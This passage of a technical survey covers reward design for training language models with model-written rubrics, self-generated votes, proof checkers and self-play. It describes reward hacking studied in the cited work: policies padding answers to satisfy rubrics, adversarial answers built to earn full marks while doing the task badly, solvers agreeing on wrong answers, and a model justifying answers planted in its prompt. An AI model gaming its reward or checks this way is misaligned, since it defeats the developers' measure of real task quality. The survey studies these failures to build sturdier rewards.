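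Rezaei and colleagues let a model add criteria to the rubric while the policy trains. At each step, their method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model lists the differences in each pair, turns the important ones into weighted criteria, and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per prompt. The new criteria can penalise a habit that appeared only during training, or reward a useful one that the original rubric did not cover.

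In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,400 prompts with human-written rubrics. Adding model-written criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over the fixed rubrics, on tests that included everyday requests and graduate-level science questions. The science questions have reference answers, but the win rates on the held-out prompts came from a Gemini model's judgments. Because the model's criteria supplemented human ones, the experiment doesn't show how a rubric written entirely by a model would perform.

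### How model-written rubrics differ from physicians'

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compares model-written rubrics with the physician-written ones in HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Qwen3-14B wrote new rubrics after it was given no examples, 20 physician-written rubrics for random questions, or 20 for the most similar questions in a training collection. A smaller Qwen model rated how closely the criteria matched the physicians' and used each rubric to grade one human-written answer per question.

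| Examples shown to the author | Similarity to physicians' criteria | Rank correlation with physicians' scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| 20 random | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| 20 from similar questions | 0.558 | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| Physicians' own rubrics | – | 1 | 0.366 |

When the rubric-writing model saw examples from similar questions, turning off its written reasoning raised the last correlation to 0.545. This condition doesn't count as writing a rubric from few labels, though, because the 20 examples change with each question and come from a large collection of expert work.

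Without examples, the model wrote criteria that were sensible but vague. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric gave points for telling her that the staff would arrange an urgent transfer and deducted points for suggesting manoeuvres she couldn't perform on herself. The zero-shot rubric had more general criteria for immediate transfer, a list of warning signs and clear steps for arranging transport.

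It also deducted points for good behaviour in five of its ten criteria, a more serious fault that the similarity score doesn't capture. For example, it deducted 5 points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The positive and negative points each added up to 17, so an answer that did everything right would score 0, while one that earned all the positive points but broke all five prohibitions would score 1. Such mistakes may explain the negative average in the table. The rubric written with examples from similar questions had only one such mistake in twelve criteria.

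### Testing criteria on sample answers

Tkachenko and colleagues try to improve rubrics by checking how draft criteria score real answers. They collect five answers to each prompt from a strong model and three from a weak one, then measure each criterion by

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

A criterion that four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers meet has a value of 0.8 − 0.33, or 0.47. Their system, Rubricon, works in three stages:

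1. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average value.
2. It adds criteria for anything missing. To find gaps, it takes unused criteria from the other drafts, compares the rubric with the request, and writes new answers that the rubric might score too generously.
3. It removes criteria with a value below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could meet.

It then repeats the last two stages. The method doesn't need people to judge individual answers, but someone must know which model is stronger. The measure can also reward a harmless habit of the strong model, such as writing at length, as if it were a sign of quality.

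To test the rubrics, they ranked eight new answers to each prompt twice, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. Over four benchmarks, the two rankings' average correlation was 0.359 for a single draft, 0.393 for the best competing method and 0.428 for Rubricon. A coding agent that could design its own procedure averaged about 0.32. These values aren't comparable with Dhole's, which compare scores across different questions. Ranking answers to the same prompt is closer to what GRPO requires, and even the best generated rubrics often ranked them differently from the experts' rubrics.

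They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions and marked its answers to 500 others with physician-written rubrics. The policy trained with Rubricon scored 4.5% (0.0315) higher than one trained with the best competing rubrics, and 20.5% higher than the starting model. These figures imply scores of about 0.61 at the start, 0.70 with the competing rubrics and 0.73 with Rubricon. Training with the competing rubrics therefore produced most of the improvement that Rubricon did.

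Grading against the physicians' criteria is a better test than asking a model which answer it generally prefers, although a model still did the marking. The lead persisted when two other models marked the same answers. But no policy was trained on the physicians' rubrics, so we don't know how much, if anything, is lost by training on model-written ones instead. Both rubric generators also saw an expert-written answer to each HealthBench question, so they didn't write those rubrics zero-shot.

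### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues' system, RubricArmor, looks for answers that a policy might use to exploit a rubric. An attacking model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion while doing the task badly. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are preserved. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

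On pairs of answers already labelled better and worse, rubrics written in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, the best competing method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, which fits the earlier finding that models often fail to notice gaps in their own checks. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark.

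They then trained three small policies using rubrics for 2,000 user requests. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Policy | Before training | Rubrics written in one attempt | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.62 | 18.18 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.93 | 30.24 | 32.38 | 33.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 41.73 | 42.15 | 42.43 |

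RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, though its lead is small for the strongest policy. GPT-4.1 judged all of these results. Correcting for length removes one source of bias in its judgments, but a human comparison would be more convincing. This study has no policy trained on expert rubrics either.

### Why policies pad their answers

Ryu and colleagues show how serious the problem in the landlord example can become. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions from RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics. In that collection, 90.2% of criteria require something to be present and only 8.6% require something to be absent. The usual rubric reward therefore measures mainly recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer covers. It does not measure precision, the share of the answer that belongs there.

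Their reward, FORK, adds precision. A model splits the answer into sentences, and each criterion has one credit to divide equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third of a credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. With recall $R$, the reward is

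$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. In the landlord example, suppose that four of the ten sentences in the long message are necessary and correct. With $\beta = 1$, its reward is 2 × 0.4 × 1.0/1.4, or 0.57. If both sentences of the short message count, its reward is 2 × 1.0 × 0.8/1.8, or 0.89, and the order reverses.

The table shows results on new medical questions. GPT-5.4 estimated recall and precision and, without a rubric, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's.

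| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length relative to start | Wins against start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| With criteria for necessity and accuracy | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| With criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 3.6 | 10.6% |
| Overall comparison with the starting model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
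| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Training with the ordinary reward made the policy cover more of the rubric, but GPT-5.4 almost always preferred the untrained model. Adding two general criteria for necessity and accuracy hardly helped. One likely reason is that each criterion is either met or not, so once an answer contains some padding, adding more doesn't lower the score further. FORK's precision, by contrast, falls with every needless sentence. The problem was milder on science questions, where the policy trained with the ordinary reward won 38.6% of comparisons.

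The win rates depend heavily on the instructions given to the judge. One variant of FORK, which used precision criteria written before training, won 20.7% of the time under the first instructions and 88.6% under the second. FORK did well under both, with 68.0% and 84.8%. But Ryu and colleagues didn't report the ordinary rubric reward under the second instructions, so its 3.1% win rate under the first may partly reflect a bias against long answers. The simple overall comparison also won nearly as often as FORK, although it covered less of the rubric.

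FORK still depends on the rubric to decide what is necessary. A sentence about the landlord's legal duty earns credit because it matches a criterion, while a useful sentence that matches no criterion counts as padding. Rezaei and colleagues give an example of such a sentence. A rubric on testing for carbon dioxide gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky, but it has no criterion for the helpful remark that this reaction is specific to the gas, so FORK would discourage the remark.

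### Fitting rubrics to expert writing

The preference for coverage can also lead a grader to rank expert writing below a model's. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removed one section from published papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement of about the same length. When the same two models were asked simply which version was better, they chose the model's text over the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. With ordinary model-written rubrics, the model's text scored higher every time.

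The rubrics were mostly long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model that summarized the whole paper in one section covered many of the listed items, while the human author lost points for items they had left out on purpose.

Li and colleagues used the expert sections as labels to improve the rubrics. They began with a general instruction for writing a rubric from the rest of the paper. After each trial, another model revised the instruction based on where the expert's text had scored too low. They used eight papers for these revisions and five others to check the result. Over seven rounds, the average gap on those five went from 4.2 points in favour of the model's text to as much as 2.8 in favour of the experts'. The final rubrics rewarded careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

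The rubrics were revised only to score human text higher, so they might simply reward human style. One check suggests they also measure quality. Well-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6's writing by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by 0.37.

They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics, which soon proved incomplete. On a scale where the human text scores 10, the model's score on this first set of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0. But on a second set, fitted to the faults that remained after this training, its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Further training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4. On a third set, not used in training, the model's final score was 9.6, up from 8.4.

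GPT-5.6 assigned these scores. In a small blind test on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons. This supports the claim that training improved the writing, but the test didn't compare the policy with an expert or with a policy trained on ordinary rubrics.

Results on other kinds of writing varied. For story continuations, where Li and colleagues fitted new rubrics to published fiction, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, and the researchers preferred the trained policy 19 times out of 20. For Wikipedia sections, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect that either the policy or the grader used in training was too weak. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B as grader ranked model text above expert text on stories and Wikipedia sections even with the fitted rubrics, while the stronger graders ranked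 the expert text higher.

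## What besides labels can tie the reward to correctness?

A policy that trains on its own votes or confidence can raise its reward by agreeing with itself, so such training tends to collapse. To prevent this, the reward must depend on something other than the policy's current answers. The options range from a second reading of the same question, which the policy still largely controls, to a proof checker outside its control.

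### A second look at the same question

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, keep the majority vote but take it from answers other than the ones they reward. They tried three versions:

- Version I pairs each question with a rephrased copy. The policy answers both eight times, and the majority answer to one decides the rewards for the other.
- Version II takes the vote from a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the policy.
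- Version III does both, so the teacher's majority answer to the rephrased question rewards the policy's answers to the original, and the reverse.

After each step, the teacher's parameters $\tilde\theta$ move slightly towards the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\tilde\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99 the teacher closes half the distance to a fixed policy in about 69 steps. At 0.9999 it would need about 6,900 steps, far more than these runs had.

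Suppose the policy starts answering 12 to every question. Version I still gives the full reward, because the rephrased copies also get the answer 12. In Version II the teacher is still solving the problems, so the constant answer gets almost no reward until the teacher also drifts toward answering 12. Consistent with this, Version I stayed stable on the MATH training set but collapsed on DAPO, while Version II was stable on both.

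The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Version I | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Version II | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Version III | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

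Versions II and III beat training on true answers on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, but fell well short of it on the three harder sets. Most of the rise from 27.8% on GSM8K probably comes from learning the expected answer format, because *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.7% for the same untrained model. The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on MATH are better evidence for the method. All three versions beat training on true answers on every set except AIME, and Version III reached 51.6% on MATH-500, compared with 47.0% for true answers.

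Two control runs help explain the gains. On MATH, ordinary majority voting on the original and rephrased questions together did almost as well as Version I, so much of that version's gain may come from more varied questions. A 32-billion-parameter model, larger than any of the policies, rephrased the questions. On DAPO, a run with the teacher frozen at its starting state still reached 15.9% on AIME, well above ordinary voting. Not relying on the current policy's own votes seems to matter more there than letting the teacher improve.

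### Votes from another model

A slowly updated copy of the policy still shares its errors. In *Co-RL*, Yang and colleagues therefore train two models at once, usually one Qwen and one Llama, with no shared parameters. Each model answers a problem 12 times, and its majority answer becomes the other model's target.

They also analyse this exchange mathematically, for a single problem with one right answer and all wrong answers merged into one. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that models A and B answer correctly. On average, training changes them at the rates

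$$\dot p_A = q(p_A)\,\phi(p_B), \qquad \dot p_B = q(p_B)\,\phi(p_A)$$

where $q$ is always positive and $\phi(p)$ is positive when a majority vote is more likely right than wrong, that is, when $p > 1/2$. Model A therefore improves only while model B's vote is usually right. Yang and colleagues prove that both models converge on the right answer if $p_A + p_B > 1$ and on the wrong one if the sum is below 1. A model that trains on its own votes converges on the right answer only if its own probability starts above 1/2.

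| Starting probabilities | Each trains on its own votes | Each trains on the other's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | One right, one wrong | Both right |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

Yang and colleagues emphasize cases like the one in the top row. In the middle row, exchanging votes makes a model unlearn the right answer, which it would have learned alone. If the starting probabilities were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two methods would do equally well on average, with half of all models ending up right. Exchanging votes helps when the model that is right tends to be more confident in its answer than the model that is wrong.

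The bottom row covers a shared error, which the exchange cannot correct. The theory treats all wrong answers as one, which makes it too pessimistic about models that make different errors. If B's majority answer is one that A never gives, all of A's answers earn 0 and A gets no update. Training does harm when both models favour the same wrong answer, which is more likely if they learned from similar data.

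Measurements of how often paired models agree support pairing models from different families. Before training, exactly one model in the pair was right on 29–31% of problems when the two came from different families, compared with 19–25% when they were copies of the same model. By the end of training, the two models' majority answers agreed on 79.8% of problems in same-family pairs and 68.4% in mixed pairs. Across twelve runs, pairs that still disagreed more had larger gains over TTRL, a method in which a model trains on its own votes.

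The table averages scores on three mathematics benchmarks, three programming benchmarks and one science benchmark. In the Co-RL runs, one model in each mixed pair also trained on rephrased questions.

| Model | Untrained | Own votes (TTRL) | Co-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
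| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL slightly outperformed training with true answers for all four models, though all the training problems were mathematical and most of the benchmarks were not. On the three mathematics benchmarks alone, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.4% when trained with true answers and 69.3% with Co-RL. Co-RL's clearest advantage is stability. TTRL collapsed late in training, and Co-RL finished about 22 points ahead of it on MATH-500 for both larger models.

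Training two models takes twice as much compute, so Yang and colleagues also trained both members of each pair with TTRL and let them vote together at test time. The Co-RL pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher. The partner does not have to be stronger. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 50.4% to 57.4% when trained alongside Qwen2.5-3B, and to 55.8% when a 3-billion-parameter model acted only as its teacher.

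### Another model's surprise

Open-ended requests have no final answer to vote on. Cross-Model Entropy, the method that Gorbett and Shirazi compared with confidence rewards, scores a response by how probable a second model finds it. If $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_\phi$ the second model, the expected log-probability of a response is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\bigr] = -\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi\bigr) - H(\pi_\theta)$$

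Raising this quantity moves the policy towards the second model and also makes its responses less varied. Without a penalty on drift, the best policy would always write the second model's most likely response. The published method compares responses token by token, so the identity is no longer exact, but training still pushes the policy in the same direction. The reward therefore trains the policy to imitate the second model, and repeating a popular misconception earns a high reward if the second model assigns it high probability.

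Gorbett and Shirazi varied the second model while training Qwen2.5-0.5B. Judges preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in 70.0% of comparisons when the second model was Gemma 4, and in 63.0% when it was a copy of the policy's starting model. When the second model was a network with random weights, the figure was still 55.8%, so part of the gain does not come from the second model's knowledge.

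Gorbett and Shirazi also say the method matches DPO training on human-style preference data. Their evidence is a 44.0% win rate against the DPO model, a narrow loss. Against a common reference model, the two had closer win rates, at 36.2% and 37.6%. They acknowledge that longer training could pull a policy into the second model's style, and they did not test for this.

### Letting a proof checker decide

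Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *JURY-RL* uses it to decide whether to reward the majority answer. The policy answers a problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the only candidate. Language models translate the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and search for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, every response with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Checking only one candidate per problem keeps the amount of computation manageable.

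If no proof turns up, the answer may be wrong or the search may simply have failed. The method then uses a fallback reward called ResZero, which ignores the leading answer and compares the rest. Let $\alpha$ be the leading answer's share of responses. For each remaining response $i$, let $z_i$ be the share of the other remaining responses that agree with it, and let $\bar{u}$ be the average of these values. The rewards are

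$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the leading answer} \\ \alpha\,(z_i - \bar{u}) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer} \end{cases}$$

with $c = 0.01$. Suppose four responses say 12, three say 15 and one says 9, and Lean cannot confirm 12:

| Answer | Responses | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 15 | 3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

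Here the majority answer is barely affected, although the paper describes this as penalising the unproven majority. The second most common answer gains, and the answer that appears only once loses most. If 12 was right and the proof search failed, training makes a wrong answer more likely. The fallback is safer once the policy is unanimous, because all eight rewards are then equal whether or not Lean accepts a proof. A policy that answers 12 to everything therefore gets no update from its own agreement.

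*JURY-RL* trained three models on the 7,500 MATH problems and tried other fallbacks. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, then ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Lean, then no reward | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Lean, then majority vote | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Majority vote without Lean | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
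| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

With ResZero, the method did as well as training on true answers. It also kept more variety, and its chance of getting at least one right answer in several attempts was 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than with true answers.

The ablation is harder to interpret. If the fallback is the majority vote, the majority answer earns 1 whether or not Lean confirms it, so the third and fourth rows describe the same reward. Yet they differ by 7.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B. *JURY-RL* attributes the gap to faster collapse when an unproven majority is rewarded, but plain voting rewards it just as often. The gap must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. It is several times larger than ResZero's average lead of 1.3 points over giving no reward.

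Lean itself checks proofs very reliably, but its verdict also depends on a faithful translation, because a valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't show that the original answer is right. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the whole pipeline accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of right answers. For a language model acting as judge, the figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. The pipeline's errors may still be harder for the policy to exploit than a judge's, since the policy would have to cause a particular mistake in translation.

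### When the model also writes the problems

These methods all start from problems that people wrote. In self-play, a proposer writes the problems for a solver, and often a single model plays both roles with different instructions.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, ties the reward in this loop to correctness by running code. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the proposer writes a short program and an input, a computer runs the program, and the solver must predict the output without running anything. The real output is the reference answer, so the reward is about as trustworthy as a label, but only for questions that a program can answer.

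R-Zero, also from 2025, has no such check and relies on the majority votes described earlier, so a popular wrong answer can become the reference for a problem that no person has seen. R-Zero also penalises the proposer for repetition.

J-Zero adds a third model, the judge, which scores each answer and so allows open-ended tasks. The proposer earns more when the solver's answers score badly, and the solver earns the score itself. Chu and colleagues also keep training the judge, on two kinds of answer pairs whose order they fix in advance:

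- They prefer the solver's answer to the proposer's own attempt at the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- They prefer an answer built from solved subtasks to one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

These rules avoid training the judge on its own scores, but they can be wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. It chose the solver's answer over the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs at first and in about 66% later. It chose the answer built from subtasks only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those early labels were wrong. That share was above half from the fourth round on, and later about 70–80%.

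They compared the method with R-Zero and with G-Zero, which has no judge and trains on preferences built from the proposer's hints. The checkable score combines results on mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The open-ended score comes from three tests of writing and everyday requests.

| Starting model and tasks | Untrained | R-Zero | G-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, checkable | 44.91 | 49.64 | 47.41 | 54.38 |
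| Qwen3-8B-Base, checkable | 50.67 | 54.99 | 53.07 | 58.55 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended | 9.58 | 12.66 | 10.89 | 20.81 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, open-ended | 13.23 | 15.54 | 15.31 | 23.41 |

J-Zero gained about twice as much as R-Zero on checkable tasks and over three times as much on open-ended ones. But its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preferences that people and AI selected together. With that judge frozen, the 4-billion-parameter policy still reached 52.72 on checkable tasks and 16.37 on open-ended ones, so most of the gain came from a reward model that the other two systems lacked. The method is "zero data" only with respect to the problems, because human preferences entered through the reward model.

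Retraining the judge mattered more for how long the gains lasted. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds and then declined, while J-Zero was still improving after ten. The run with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues used benchmark scores to choose the stopping point for every system, which a user without labels could not do. *R-Diverse*, a 2026 paper, also reports that R-Zero's early gains fade, and attributes this to problems that look different but repeat the same underlying patterns. *Position*, also from 2026, argues more generally that self-play stalls when new problems add nothing that the solver can learn from.

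No common test ranks all these systems. In *Survive or Collapse*, the setup closest to Absolute Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting program outputs from about 14% to 71%. The model was trained on exactly that task, so the gain is weak evidence of how Absolute Zero would do on J-Zero's much broader benchmarks.

### A gate on the problems

In self-play, the designer can control which problems enter training and how answers are rewarded. Pu and colleagues varied the two separately, using Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver on the program-output task.

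With the gate on, a problem entered the training pool only if its program ran successfully and printed the same output twice; with the gate off, any readable problem entered. The solver's reward was either grounded (1 for matching the real output) or based on agreement (the share of its 16 answers that agreed with each other). The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, where accuracy meant matching the real output if the proposer was grounded and matching the proposer's own claimed output if it was not.

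A repeat of the experiment used a small artificial language with 15 operations on two whole numbers, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. The model had not seen the language in pretraining, and its programs are deterministic. The table shows final accuracy.

| Proposer | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
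| Grounded | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every reward worked with the gate and failed without it. With the gate on, even a solver that never saw a real output did nearly as well as a grounded one. The gate made the same difference on two other tests, predicting a program's input and writing code.

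Without the gate, the two solver rewards failed for different reasons. The agreement reward led the solver to settle on shared answers whether or not they were right. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward was near 1 while its accuracy was near 0. The grounded reward failed because the pool filled with programs whose output can change from run to run, for instance with the arbitrary order in which Python lists the members of a set. Matching the output of one run is then luck, so the reward carried little information.

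With an agreement reward, bad problems can earn high rewards and harm training, because a solver that has converged on a stock answer gets the full reward even on a problem that has no answer.

### Why access to the truth sped up collapse

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, training collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer checked against real outputs writes cleaner, more sharply defined programs. The solver's answers agree more easily on such programs, so it reaches full agreement sooner, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the agreed answer is right.

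The proposer's reward suggests another explanation, which the paper did not test. A grounded proposer gets the most reward when the solver is actually wrong, so it looks for problems the solver fails. If the solver makes the same mistake repeatedly, the agreement reward would then reinforce that mistake.

With the gate on, the same pairing reached 67%, so access to the truth did no harm by itself. The effect may also be specific to the Python setting. In the small language, the run finished at 38% with the grounded proposer and 18% with the ungrounded one, the opposite of the paradox.

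### A gate that leaks

In runs with an agreement reward and an ungrounded proposer, Pu and colleagues also let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the failed programs through the gate. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test problems fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.20$, but it was 0.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.40$. This failure was not visible in an average over a wider mix of tests, which was still slightly above its starting value at $\varepsilon = 0.40$.

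A gate with leak rate $\varepsilon$ has $J = 1 - \varepsilon$. Training failed at a leak rate of 0.4, where $J = 0.6$ is well above the threshold of zero for random errors in a reward. Pu and colleagues attribute the failure to feedback, since bad problems change the policy that writes the next ones. But $J$ here describes the gate, not the reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad problems that the gate admits, not the share of bad problems in the pool. If 90% of proposals failed the check, a leak rate of just 0.05 would make 31% of the admitted problems bad.

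One follow-up suggests that results vary a good deal between single runs. Training with a strict gate for 150 steps and then a leak of 0.05 gave 48.1% at step 500, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict. Yet a leak of the same size from the start had done almost no damage.

### How general is the result?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability and that no reward they tested is sufficient without one. The second conclusion is limited by their own experiment in a small language, where grounded solvers did not collapse without a gate. The solvers started at 53% accuracy and finished at 50% and 58%, differences within sampling error on a test of only 150 problems. Pu and colleagues argue that the language itself acts as a gate because its programs cannot be ambiguous. If so, the requirement is that each problem have one definite answer, however the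 designer ensures it.

That requirement is not sufficient in general, because the DAPO problems all have definite answers and training on them with majority voting still collapsed in the experiments described earlier. The gated runs may have avoided collapse only because they were shorter. At eight problems per step, their 700 steps covered 5,600 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall after roughly 6,400 to 9,600.

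The gate also grounds training by running every program, so even the solver trained on agreement gets problems that a computer has checked, though not their answers. R-Zero has no such check for its word problems, because a program can't easily tell whether a question in ordinary English has exactly one answer. The Python result is strong evidence for filtering problems wherever code can do it, but it comes from one small model and one kind of task.

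## What do zero, one or a few labelled examples change?

Running every program ties training to correctness only on tasks where code can determine the correct answer. For other tasks, developers can collect labels, but each one takes an expert's time, so they want as few as possible. A model that writes a verifier or a rubric can use these labels in several ways.

Suppose a model has to write a verifier that checks whether an answer gives the correct delivery date for a parcel, based on an email. One email, sent on Monday 2 March, gives the delivery date as "next Friday", and an expert labels the correct date as 13 March.

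- The label settles what the task means, because "next Friday" could also be 6 March.
- It can expose an error. A verifier that accepts only dates written as 2026-03-13 will reject the expert's own answer.
- It can choose between drafts, for instance between a verifier that expects the 6th and one that expects the 13th.
- If the verifier returns scores, a few labels for right and wrong answers can set the threshold for passing.

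One label shows one accepted form of an answer, but not which of its features are required. If the label is "13 March", it is unclear whether "Friday the 13th" is also correct, or whether an answer that adds a delivery time should fail.

Without labels, a model that writes a verifier can test it only on cases the model invents, and in VerifierBench these tests often repeated the model's own mistake. One solution labelled correct would have been enough to detect the worst failures there, which were verifiers that rejected every case.

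Even a full set of labels can't distinguish behaviours that earn the same reward on every example. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems with the true answer included in each prompt, so copying the answer and solving the problem earned the same labelled reward. When the prompt later contained a random answer instead, the model tended to justify that answer. Another run used a one-sentence criterion written by a person, which rewarded solutions that led logically from the question to an answer, whether or not the answer matched. This criterion separated solving from copying, and the model trained with it scored over 80% on the same test.

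### How much a clean test proves

If a verifier is wrong on a share $e$ of cases, it gets $n$ independent cases right with probability $(1-e)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $e$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The last column of the table shows how easily a fairly poor verifier passes the same test.

| Cases judged without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance that a verifier with a 20% error rate passes |
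|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | 53% | 41% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 100 | 3% | under one in a billion |

If a verifier judges one labelled example correctly, we know that it doesn't fail on every example, but little else. If it makes no errors on a larger test of $n$ labelled examples, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is close to $3/n$, so halving the bound takes about twice as many labels.

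Ten labels are even weaker evidence because they must be split to test the false positive and false negative rates separately. If a verifier judges five right answers and five wrong ones without a mistake, each error rate could still be as high as 45%. If both were that high, $J$ would be only 0.10, so ten correct verdicts barely show that the reward favours right answers over wrong ones.

Using the same labels to choose between draft verifiers weakens the bound further. A verifier that is wrong on 26% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing a ten-case test. If a model writes 20 such verifiers with independent errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The chosen verifier needs to be tested on labels that weren't used to choose it.

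### Why the bound weakens during training

The bound applies to answers drawn the same way as the test cases. If the test cases came from the untrained policy, the bound describes that policy's answers and may not hold after training, because training changes how often each kind of answer appears.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this change for a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward treats all accepted answers alike, so $q$ rises if training makes the wrong ones more common at a faster rate than the right ones. This happens exactly when

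$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

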